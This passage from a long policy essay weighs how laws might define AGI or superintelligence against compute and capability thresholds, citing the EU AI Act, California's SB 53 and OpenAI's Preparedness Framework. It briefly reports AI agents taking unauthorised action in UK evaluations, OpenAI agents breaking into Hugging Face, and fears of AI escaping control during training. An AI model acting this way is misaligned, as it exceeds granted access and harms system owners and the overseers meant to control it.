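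The sponsors could reserve "superintelligence" for systems that exceed the best human experts across most domains and still keep the law broad. The precursor provisions already cover models that evade shutdown or carry out cyberattacks, whatever their general intelligence, and the pause covers large models whatever they can do. Adding a requirement of autonomy, as S. 2938 does, would exclude more harmless systems, but a company could then avoid the ban by selling the model without the software that lets it act by itself. Under this much higher standard, the "easily be modified" clause would be more useful than it is in the summary, because it would apply to models one step away from meeting the standard.

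The sponsors will probably have a chance to make such changes, because bills lapse when a Congress ends and they will have to reintroduce theirs unless it passes before January 3, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) includes bans on superintelligence among the proposals with emerging bipartisan support, but warns that divided government makes any law uncertain. Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support the bill. Even if they did, Trump could veto it. To override him, the sponsors would need two-thirds of each chamber, including many members who might accept a ban on hypothetical machines but not one that could cover a product their constituents use at work.

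## The case for regulating by generality, computing power or dangerous capability instead

The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" are useful in public debate about where AI companies are going, but a legal duty or penalty should depend on something an official can check. Matthijs Maas takes roughly this position in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. The main candidates for such a test are how general a model is, how much computation went into training it, and whether it has a particular dangerous ability.

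Maas gives the form-based terms a good deal of credit. People know them, and even a citizen who doubts that anyone will ever build AGI can object to a company's trying. The terms also get governments to think about systems that don't exist yet, when they might otherwise react only to the latest release. He doesn't think vagueness ruins a term for these purposes. Nobody can say exactly where "the environment" begins and ends, and there is still such a thing as environmental policy. (The comparison can be taken a step further, since a factory owner's duties come from limits on particular pollutants, not from the word "environment".)

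He sees problems beyond vagueness with basing legal duties on such terms. They go in and out of fashion, as "strong AI" did, and a statute may outlast the term it uses. People also tend to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once machines have it, so "real AGI" might always seem imminent, and a law that applied only to AGI might never apply to anything. Finally, a system can do great harm with one dangerous ability while being mediocre at everything else.

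Among form-based terms, Maas therefore prefers "general-purpose AI system" and "foundation model" (a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks). Such models already exist, and both terms would still apply however capable they became. He calls compute thresholds useful but possibly unstable. He concludes that definitions based on critical capabilities may be the most promising for regulation, although many need much more work before a legislature could use them. He wrote this in 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act.

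Sarma and colleagues give similar advice to governments planning for AGI. They recommend reviewing plans when observable events occur, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are precise enough for deciding when to review a plan. A legal duty would need more precision, because "half of AI research" raises the same difficulties as "most economically valuable work".

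### Generality without the comparison with humans

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, defines these as models that show "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market.

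One of the AGI definitions in Maas's list covers systems that "achieve or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks". The EU's definition is also form-based and requires breadth, but it doesn't mention human performance, so an official doesn't have to decide which humans to compare a model with. Its terms "competently" and "wide range" are still vague.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address much of this vagueness. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission says that amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter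 per token), such a model would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields, so the final version excludes more small models.

A provider can usually tell from the figure and its training records whether its model is general-purpose, and has to argue about generality under the Act's wording only in unusual cases. As Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains, a model above 10²³ operations is not general-purpose if its competence is too narrow, as with a model that only transcribes speech. A model below the figure can exceptionally qualify if it is competent at many different tasks. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing the Act.

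This arrangement also works because the duties are fairly light. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the definition covers a harmless model, the provider does some unnecessary paperwork. Under the Sanders bill, a similar mistake could expose an executive to prosecution. The EU's experience is therefore evidence that a form-based term can support moderate duties, but much weaker evidence that one could support a ban.

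Regulators also have little experience yet with enforcing rules on general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, and sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer. It found that most definitions of general-purpose AI were in guidance and strategy documents rather than binding law. Only 22 percent of the provisions it identified were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define the term.

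### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act reserves its heavier duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, bases this class on "high-impact capabilities", which another article defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Since that would be difficult to establish for every model, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

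A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, explains that developers plan their training runs and allocate computing resources in advance, so they can often tell early that a model will cross the threshold. The provider also has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These extra duties end if the provider convinces the Commission that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones despite crossing the threshold.

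Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the best way to pick out the models that deserve closer scrutiny. A study for the Commission with the same main title, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), comes to a similar conclusion, though Heim worked on both, so they aren't independent. Both favor compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training. Large training runs are also so expensive that a high threshold mostly affects rich companies.

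Outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the developer's code. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The company that rents out the chips could do this calculation from its own records. An auditor could compare the result with an estimate based on the number of parameters and tokens, and ask for an explanation if the two were far apart.

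American state laws set the compute threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Schwab and colleagues note. The law puts most of its duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold.

The figures also have different legal roles. In the EU, exceeding 10²⁵ is evidence that a model is among the most capable, but the provider of a large, unremarkable model can try to rebut it. In California, 10²⁶ is part of the definition, so a foundation model above it is a frontier model however capable it is, which makes California's rule easier to predict than the EU's.

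Regulating by generality or computing power gives up some of the technology neutrality that supporters of form-based terms value. The AI Act originally regulated AI systems by their uses, whatever the technique. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, calls the one-dimensional compute thresholds a significant departure from the original approach.

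### A threshold for one danger

A capability threshold starts from a particular harm. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, has one for biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable and severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It then describes the ability that would make the harm much more likely. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with the tools of 2021, it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

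Each part of this sentence narrows the threshold. An expert may not need the model, so the threshold is based on how much it helps a novice. Helping an expert create something new and highly dangerous falls under a higher level, "Critical". The year matters because if OpenAI compared each new model with last year's, every model might add only a little, and none would ever reach the threshold.

OpenAI then runs automated evaluations that take relatively few resources on the models the framework covers, and investigates further if the results suggest that a model may have the ability. For example, researchers could give a safe stand-in task to 200 novices, half of them with access to the model. If 30 of the novices with access succeeded and only 10 of the others did, the model would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. Someone would still have to decide whether a 20-point increase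 on a stand-in task amounts to "meaningful help" with the real task.

An internal group then reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. At the High level, the company must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development.

This definition still refers to people, but in a different role than definitions of AGI do. The test compares what a novice can do with and without the model, so nobody has to judge whether the model is as intelligent as the novice.

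OpenAI wrote this threshold for itself, and a legislature adopting it would have to decide how much of the wording to put into law. California's SB 53 specifies the harm but lets developers choose the capability thresholds. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident, including ones that involve weapons of mass destruction. Large developers must have capability thresholds for such risks and publish a framework that explains how they set and assess them.

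### Two models and five triggers

Training Meta's Llama 3 405B, a large model by 2024 standards, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the Austrian regulator RTR, as cited in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Wren, an imaginary newer model with 30 billion parameters, took 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, and another 3 × 10²³ to teach it to reason. The total is 3 × 10²⁴, less than a twelfth of Llama's.

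Wren is smaller than Llama, but it can do more computation when answering a question. It may generate 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers a hard question. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so such an answer takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is about seven times the 8 × 10¹⁴ operations Llama needs for a 1,000-token answer, and none of it counts as training. Suppose this extra reasoning lets Wren give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, while Llama can't.

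| Trigger | Llama 3 405B | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI model (10²³ operations, generates language) | Caught | Caught |
| EU presumption of systemic risk (10²⁵) | Caught | Missed, unless the Commission designates it |
| California and New York frontier model (10²⁶) | Missed | Missed |
| OpenAI's High threshold for biology, if it were law | Missed | Caught |
| A law on "AGI" | Depends on the choice of humans and tasks | Depends on the choice of humans and tasks |

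The EU's presumption selects the less dangerous model, and the American thresholds select neither. Counting Wren's training more generously would probably not solve this. Suppose Wren had learned to reason from a trillion tokens of worked solutions that Llama generated. Producing them would have taken about 8 × 10²³ operations, which would bring Wren's total to 3.8 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's line. Wren would cross it only if its total also included the training of Llama itself. Erben and colleagues suggest counting, by default, all the computation that contributes directly to the finished model's parameters. That might well include the worked solutions, but it probably wouldn't include Llama's original training.

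Modified models raise a similar difficulty. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama, that is almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule exempts the many businesses that adapt models for customer service or translation, but it would also exempt a company that spent 10²⁴ operations on making Llama good at biology, even though that training might be enough to take the model over a biology threshold.

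The example is somewhat unfair to compute thresholds because it assumes that the result of Wren's biology test is already known. Somebody would have to run the test, and Wren's developer might never do so if no law required it. Most models of Wren's size are also not especially dangerous, so a regulator who used compute to choose which models to examine would do better on average than this pair suggests.

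### Scoring the terms

The grades in the table are for a law meant to prevent harm on a very large scale, and are based on Schuett's six criteria and a seventh, ex ante clarity. "AGI" means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the capability threshold is OpenAI's High threshold for biology. The grades are judgements, and another reader could reasonably move several of them up or down a step.

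| Criterion | AGI | EU general-purpose AI model | Compute threshold of 10²⁵ | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out harmless systems | Poor | Poor, since it covers most chatbots | Fair | Good |
| Includes dangerous systems | Fair, but misses narrow ones | Fair, but misses narrow ones | Fair, but misses efficient ones | Good for the listed danger only |
| Precise | Poor | Fair, with the guidelines | Good, once it is clear what to count | Fair |
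| Understandable | Fair, since people know the word but disagree about it | Good | Poor | Good |
| Practicable | Poor | Good | Good | Fair, since tests are slow and expensive |
| Flexible | Good | Good | Poor, unless somebody updates it | Good |
| Clear before training | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |

The term "AGI" gets a clear "good" only for flexibility, and "general-purpose AI model" is flexible too. General-purpose AI gets a low mark for covering harmless systems, but this matters less than it might because the EU attaches only light duties to the term by itself.

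A developer can calculate its training compute before it starts, but the total is only loosely related to the harm. A capability threshold describes the harm well, but the developer may not know whether its model crosses that threshold until training is over. An obvious solution is to use both. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to find models for further scrutiny, then examining those models more closely to learn how dangerous each one is. A company that planned to exceed the compute threshold would tell the regulator and test the model, and the strictest duties would apply only if the tests found a dangerous ability. Some companies would run unnecessary tests if the compute threshold were too low, and the regulator might not hear about a model like Wren until somebody had misused it if the threshold were too high.

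### When training gets cheaper

Even supporters of compute thresholds accept that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues point out that developers once got most of their improvements from the first, very large phase of training. Now they also get them from letting models reason for longer, from training on data that other models generate, and from frequent updates, which make it unclear when a model is new. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on the International AI Safety Report to argue that rules based only on the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

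The usual answer is to update the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that tests of capability should supplement them. But as of July 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵. It isn't obvious whether the Commission should lower it, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation, or raise it, because a growing number of ordinary models exceed it as budgets grow.

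To resolve this, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to mark a fixed level of ability. The Commission would raise the compute threshold as training runs grew. This keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it protects the public only if the most dangerous models are also among those trained with the most compute. That is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between cyberattacks and biology.

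### When the frontier moves

If the threshold moves with the most advanced models, a model can also fall below it without changing. Llama 3 405B was close to the frontier in 2024, but by late 2026 other models were well ahead of it, so it has probably lost its "high-impact capabilities" under the EU's definition. Its provider could use that to argue against the presumption that it has them, while anyone who had downloaded the model could still do as much with it as before. Maas warns that definitions of this kind can fail to cover models that are no longer at the frontier but are still harmful.

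The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites "potential societal adaptation" to more advanced models in defending a moving threshold. The argument makes sense for some dangers. If an old model can find flaws in software, defenders with a better model can find and repair the same flaws first. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because a better model doesn't by itself protect anyone from a disease, and vaccines take time to test and distribute. A legislature could use a moving threshold where defences improve along with the models, and a fixed capability threshold where they don't.

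### Dangers that nobody has listed

Capability thresholds work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Maas replies that regulators have this problem with every technology, and that it is no reason to ignore the dangers they know about. That is true, but the problem is more serious for general-purpose models, because what they can do sometimes surprises even their developers.

Broader triggers help here because if a law requires developers to examine every model above some level of generality or compute, the examiners may notice things that weren't on a list of dangers. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, in ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. The evaluators found this behaviour while testing the agents' capabilities. A law that required only a yes-or-no answer for each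 listed danger might have given them no reason to report it.

### Testing comes after training

Tests can detect a dangerous ability only after a model has acquired it, and by then somebody could steal or leak the model's parameters. Developers can find the ability sooner by testing the model during training, and a compute threshold can require security measures before training starts. But a capability threshold by itself mainly controls what happens to a model after it exists.

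How much this matters depends on which harm one fears most. A test before release comes in time if the fear is that a criminal will use a released model to make a weapon, but it may come too late if the fear is that a system will escape its developer's control during training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears such an escape, so its draft treaty limits computation without waiting for test results. Someone who shares that fear could accept everything in the scoring table and still think that "clear before training" outweighs all the other criteria combined.

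### Models or uses

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think that regulating general-purpose models is mostly a mistake, whatever criterion triggers the rules. The same model can screen job applicants, where the risk is discrimination; write children's stories, where it is unsuitable material; and draft contracts, where it is invented facts or leaked client information. These uses have little in common beyond the model's technical features, such as its size and training compute. Those features are easy to measure, but Wang and colleagues consider them poor proxies for many of the harms. They expect rules for general-purpose models to be broad and shallow, and would rather regulate particular uses and their effects.

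The case for regulating uses is strong in hiring or legal work, because an employer or law firm chose to use the model, and a regulator can inspect what it does and fine it. Schwab and colleagues give an example where this works less well. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, and people can then produce such images wherever the model is available. A regulator could try to find each user afterwards, but only the developer can address the problem before release. The same is true of help with a biological weapon, where the user is unlikely to come forward to a regulator.

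## The case for dropping the terms

A government can regulate AI by computing power or dangerous abilities and still talk about AGI in its speeches and strategy papers. Some critics would drop the word there too, for different reasons. Some think that "general intelligence" doesn't refer to anything real. Others think that AGI is a bad goal for researchers and gives a few companies too much influence over what everyone else works on. A third group cares mostly about policy and argues that no sensible decision depends on whether a company has built AGI. Few of these critics were writing about the wording of statutes, so an argument can be right about research or economics and still matter little for law.

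### Is there any general intelligence to define?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun (2026), argues that people are wrong to take themselves as the model of general intelligence, as they usually do. On its account, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and handling objects, and poor at most other things. People don't notice the gaps because everyone around them has the same ones. The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. He is extraordinary only by human standards, since programmers can now write software that beats him without much difficulty.

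Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would require acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. They claim only that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of any of these, so real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks.

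A small calculation supports them. Suppose a task is to give the right yes-or-no verdict after hearing the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. There are 2³⁰ possible sets of answers, about a billion, and each needs a verdict. Most possible tasks of this sort follow no pattern and can only be learned by memorising about a billion verdicts. Hassabis could fairly answer that nobody would want to learn such tasks, because the ones people care about do have patterns. The dispute is then about which tasks should count, and it is hard to see what discovery about the brain would settle that.

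Goldfeder and colleagues argue that neither a broad nor a narrow definition of AGI works. If the definition covers every computable task, no system with finite resources can meet it. In support, they cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method works best for every problem. If the definition covers only the tasks that people do, or get paid for, a system might meet it, but then the definition isn't really about generality. They also want a definition that lets researchers measure progress, and they think OpenAI's doesn't, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

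For a legislature, the complaint that human abilities aren't truly general is mostly about the label. Congress could replace "artificial superintelligence" in S. 2938 with "Class A system", keep the rest of the definition, and cover the same systems. Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of quibbling over words, and answer that words matter a great deal when they set the goal of a whole field. That is a good answer for someone who runs a laboratory, but legislators can define the terms in a statute however they like.

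Their substitute would make a poor legal term too. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. But "any task" demands more than the "most domains" of the American bills, and they deliberately leave "useful" undefined. Learning speed doesn't give a single ranking either. If one system learns 90 tasks out of 100 in a minute each but never learns the other ten, and another learns all 100 but takes an hour over each, someone would have to decide which is more adaptable.

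### Three measurements under one name

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint by Aguilera Briones (2026), reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the definitions. Google DeepMind's levels measure how well a system performs and across how wide a range of tasks. A definition from psychological testing requires a system to match a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability. The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns skills it wasn't prepared for. More evidence about a system won't reconcile these definitions, just as better scales wouldn't settle whether the "biggest" boxer is the tallest or the heaviest.

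To show this, Aguilera Briones takes a claim typical of 2023 to 2025, that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim can hold under a definition that requires only performance, provided everyone accepts the list of tasks. It fails under Chollet's definition, and it fails under the psychological definition because the systems then available had serious deficits in abilities such as storing long-term memories. Under a definition about replacing workers, nobody could judge it without evidence from the labour market. The claim sounds stronger than it is because it borrows the "well-educated adult" from the psychological definition without requiring a system to match that adult all round. Newer systems might do better, but the verdict would still depend on the definition chosen.

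On this view, evidence may never settle the argument because calling something intelligent partly expresses approval. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts "essentially contested" and took his examples from politics, art and morality. Competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply these concepts even when they agree on the facts.

The confusion also benefits some of the people involved. Aguilera Briones points out that the same company can tell one audience that AGI is close when it is raising money and tell another that AGI is distant when it wants to avoid regulation. Whoever sets the definition also determines when someone can announce that AGI has arrived, which could affect share prices, contracts and legal duties. None of this shows that anyone keeps the term vague on purpose, and Aguilera Briones does not infer motives from benefits.

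In the preprint, Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for grading definitions of "AGI" rather than arguing for abolishing the word. A separate record would show who wrote each definition, who gains from how it classifies systems, who certifies that a system meets it and who can change it. Countries that import definitions from abroad would need the capacity to contest and revise them. So far, only Aguilera Briones, who also selected the definitions, has tried the procedure. The record would matter just as much without the word "AGI", because companies also write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which creates the same conflict of interest.

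### "The environment" and "energy"

Maas's comparison with environmental policy is the obvious reply to the charge that AGI is too ill-defined to use. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* he makes the same point about energy policy, which is more instructive because physicists have an exact definition of energy, but energy ministries don't organise their work around it. Rice contains energy, but the agriculture ministry deals with it. Energy policy forms a single field because it covers a set of related problems, such as maintaining the electricity supply and paying for fuel.

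The comparison with "energy" works well for naming a field or an official body. Congress did something similar when it told the Pentagon's steering committee to study AGI without settling what AGI is. The comparison works less well for a binding rule, which needs some way to tell which products it covers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Vagueness is also less dangerous in "energy" than in "AGI" because no company raises money by promising to invent energy first, so nobody stands to gain much from stretching the word.

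### AGI as a goal for research

Even someone who accepts that "AGI" has a usable meaning can think it does harm as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) name six problems. They think that all six exist throughout AI research and that talk of AGI makes them worse.

- People use the term as if they agreed on what it means, so they never argue openly about what the goal should be. This is the "illusion of consensus".
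- Vague goals lead to bad science. If researchers claim that a model has "imagination" without specifying what would count against the claim, almost any result can seem to support it.
- Definitions present a choice of values as a technical matter. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves ethical and political judgement.
- Incentives or luck can make a poor goal popular, in what they call a "goal lottery". Researchers chase top scores on well-known tests because the scores bring money and reputation, even when they predict little about how a model performs in use.
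- Developers put off deciding what a tool is for by promising that it will do everything. "Generality debt" is a play on "technical debt", the programmers' name for shortcuts that cost more to fix later.
- Most people whose lives AGI would change have no part in setting the goal. Nor do many experts in the fields it would supposedly master, and few universities can afford the computing power to pursue it.

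One case they mention illustrates several of these at once. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's public definition is instead about outperforming people at valuable work. A company could automate half of all office jobs and earn little because competitors offered the same service for less. It could also earn $100 billion from a fairly ordinary chatbot with enough subscribers. Choosing profit as the measure was a judgment about what matters, and the public had no say in it.

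Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them by different routes, and let more disciplines and affected communities help choose them. A laboratory might aim to reduce missed fractures in X-rays from rural clinics, and doctors could tell it whether it had succeeded. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. On its own, that goal is at least as vague as AGI, though they point out that people already have good methods for checking whether a particular technology meets its users' needs.

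They also consider the view that researchers should keep AGI as the goal and define it better, as Google DeepMind's levels try to do. They admit that they can't rule out that this will work. But they think people want AGI as a goal largely because it gives the field a single vision, which is what they object to. They also doubt that a careful definition can overcome the term's cultural associations, which let interested parties project a utopia or a catastrophe onto it and ask for more power and resources.

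One argument for keeping the word is that companies will go on pursuing AGI whatever academics call it, and the public needs the word to hold them to account for that goal. Maas, who makes this argument, also warns that talk of AGI can make it seem inevitable, so people may discuss how to cope with it instead of whether to build it.

These positions are partly compatible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address researchers, who can choose another goal. Citizens and legislators are usually discussing someone else's goal, and they have to name it to do so. Still, accountability requires the specificity that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for, because a company that never commits to a meaning can always tell its critics that they have misunderstood.

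### Why a declaration of AGI might change nothing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the policy argument in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the atomic bomb exploded, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could point to such a moment for AGI, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

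To show why nobody could point to the moment, they imagine a much better version of o3, a model OpenAI had just released that could search the web and use software tools. Such a system would beat any human at chess by downloading a chess program. It would also outperform people at many other tasks and so meet some definitions of AGI, but it would probably still fail badly at a lot of real work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden change, mainly because of diffusion, the process by which businesses and other institutions take up a technology. Companies have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt the law. This took decades for electricity and computing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that society chooses some of the limits on what AI does. An AI system can't take over a medical researcher's job if society refuses to let it run large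 experiments on people, however clever it is. They therefore regard "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" as a description of the world, which nobody can establish by testing a system in a laboratory.

In discussing danger, they also distinguish a system's capability, which is its capacity to solve tasks, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give it. A model might be able to design an excellent experiment, but it can't order the chemicals unless somebody connects it to a supplier. They conclude that regulators should watch how companies deploy AI, and that no particular level of intelligence marks the point where humans lose control.

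If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, several existing policies make little sense. A government that funded a Manhattan Project for AGI wouldn't know when to stop paying. Export controls on chips might keep a rival a few months behind, but that matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments helped industries adopt AI productively and safely.

### When systems act on their own

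The comparison with electricity is weakest for systems that can learn and act without much help. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* reproduces an exchange in which the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put one version of this objection to Nadella. If a model could learn on the job as people do, copies of it would be at work throughout the economy, each learning a different job, and unlike human workers they could pool what they learned. A model that learned a task in one hospital could perform it in all the others the next day.

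This would remove one bottleneck, the training of workers. Hospitals would still need to change their procedures, and somebody would still have to accept liability for mistakes. This change also depends on a kind of learning that Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2025 as an open research problem. If developers solve it, the case for slow diffusion will be much weaker. The history of electricity is better evidence about AI that people have to install and supervise than about AI that can install itself.

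Some harms don't require diffusion. If 3 percent of companies adopt a system each year, it will take more than 16 years to reach half of them, and its effect on the average company will grow slowly. But a serious cyberattack needs only one copy of the system and one person willing to use it, and sometimes it doesn't need the person. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had decided to give them access to its systems. The agents used their capabilities to gain more power than OpenAI had intended, so people don't always control how much power a capable system has.

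Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that better containment might have prevented the attack, and that OpenAI didn't need to call its models AGI to know that something had gone wrong. The second point seems right. The attack gives a regulator a strong reason to act before a technology has spread, but the regulator should look for the ability to break into computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think bottlenecks will probably continue to constrain AI research, but they admit they could be wrong and want early-warning systems in case AI begins to improve itself without limit. They say a system could do that without being AGI, and that an AGI might not come close to doing it.

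### High and low AGI

Others would rather repair the term than drop it. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, divides AGI according to who builds it and why. "Low" AGI is commercial and public-facing. Companies sell it to as many customers as possible and are accountable to regulators and the public, and product releases set the pace of development. "High" AGI belongs to the state. Its purpose is military, intelligence or strategic advantage, it operates in secret, and its builders answer to a national command. The labels don't refer to how intelligent a system is. They come from international relations, where "high politics" means security and survival and "low politics" means issues such as trade.

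Max wants a better label than "dual-use", which suggests a single technology with a civilian and a military application, although companies and security services build different systems under different rules. Governments also think about the two kinds of system differently. Officials who negotiate technical standards deal with specific problems and people they know, while those who plan for war reason about an adversary in the abstract. Max therefore expects rival states to keep cooperating on safety standards for commercial systems while competing in secret over military ones. American and Chinese officials could use the distinction to agree on which systems their talks cover.

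Dividing AGI into high and low doesn't fix the definition of AGI itself. Max describes AGI as performing at or beyond human proficiency across varied domains, which raises the familiar questions of which humans and which domains. Yet the example of low AGI is the kind of model that companies already offered as consumer services, so either AGI existed years ago or the example doesn't fit the definition. The boundary between high and low would also be hard to draw in a statute. If a company sold the same model to the public and to an intelligence agency, it would be low AGI for the first customer and high AGI for the second. That might be a reason to have different inspectors for each, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether the model was AGI.

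### A regulator who never used the words

A regulator that dropped "AGI" and "superintelligence" from its rules, reports and speeches would no longer have to decide whether a company's claim to have built AGI was true before acting on a dangerous model, and a company couldn't escape a duty by arguing that its model wasn't "real" AGI. The regulator's staff could spend their time on questions they can answer, such as whether a model can hack into a bank. The regulator would also stop giving official support to the idea that AGI is inevitable.

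A legislature that dropped the terms would still have to write many definitions. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, warns that changing a few words can substantially alter a law's reach. That applies to "frontier model" as much as to "AGI". Some people would like to avoid even the word "AI". AFP reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the American AI Bill of Rights, called defining it "a mug's game" and wanted the document to cover any technology that affects people's rights. That approach would suit a rule about benefit decisions or policing, where officials can identify the people affected, but it would be less useful for a model that hasn't yet affected anyone.

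Dropping the terms would hurt the regulator most when it had to explain its rules to the public. Rules about training runs, cyberattacks and stolen model parameters can look like unrelated technicalities, and the public may not see that they all concern a project that companies openly describe as building AGI. The regulator would also find it harder to ask whether that project should go ahead at all.

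The law also couldn't avoid the words entirely, because other people would go on using them. If a company told investors that it had achieved AGI and they later sued, a court would have to work out what the company had meant and what the investors had reasonably understood, even if no statute used the term.

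## Can a test show that a system qualifies?

Enforcing a statute that used "AGI" or "superintelligence" would require some way to show that a particular system met the statute's definition. Researchers have been trying to measure general intelligence in machines for about twenty years, mainly to track their progress. A court would hold these measurements to a higher standard than researchers do, because a developer facing prison or the loss of its business would dispute the choices behind the score.

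### A formula for intelligence

IQ scores compare people with one another. Someone with an IQ of 115 has done better than about 84 percent of people of the same age. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, argue that a relative score suits machines badly, since one machine can be many orders of magnitude better than another, and the ranking changes whenever the technology improves. They wanted an absolute measure that would work for any system. After surveying some seventy informal definitions, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts, they settled on the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

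Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the system under test.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, provided that the rewards in each never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
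- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that the tester chooses.
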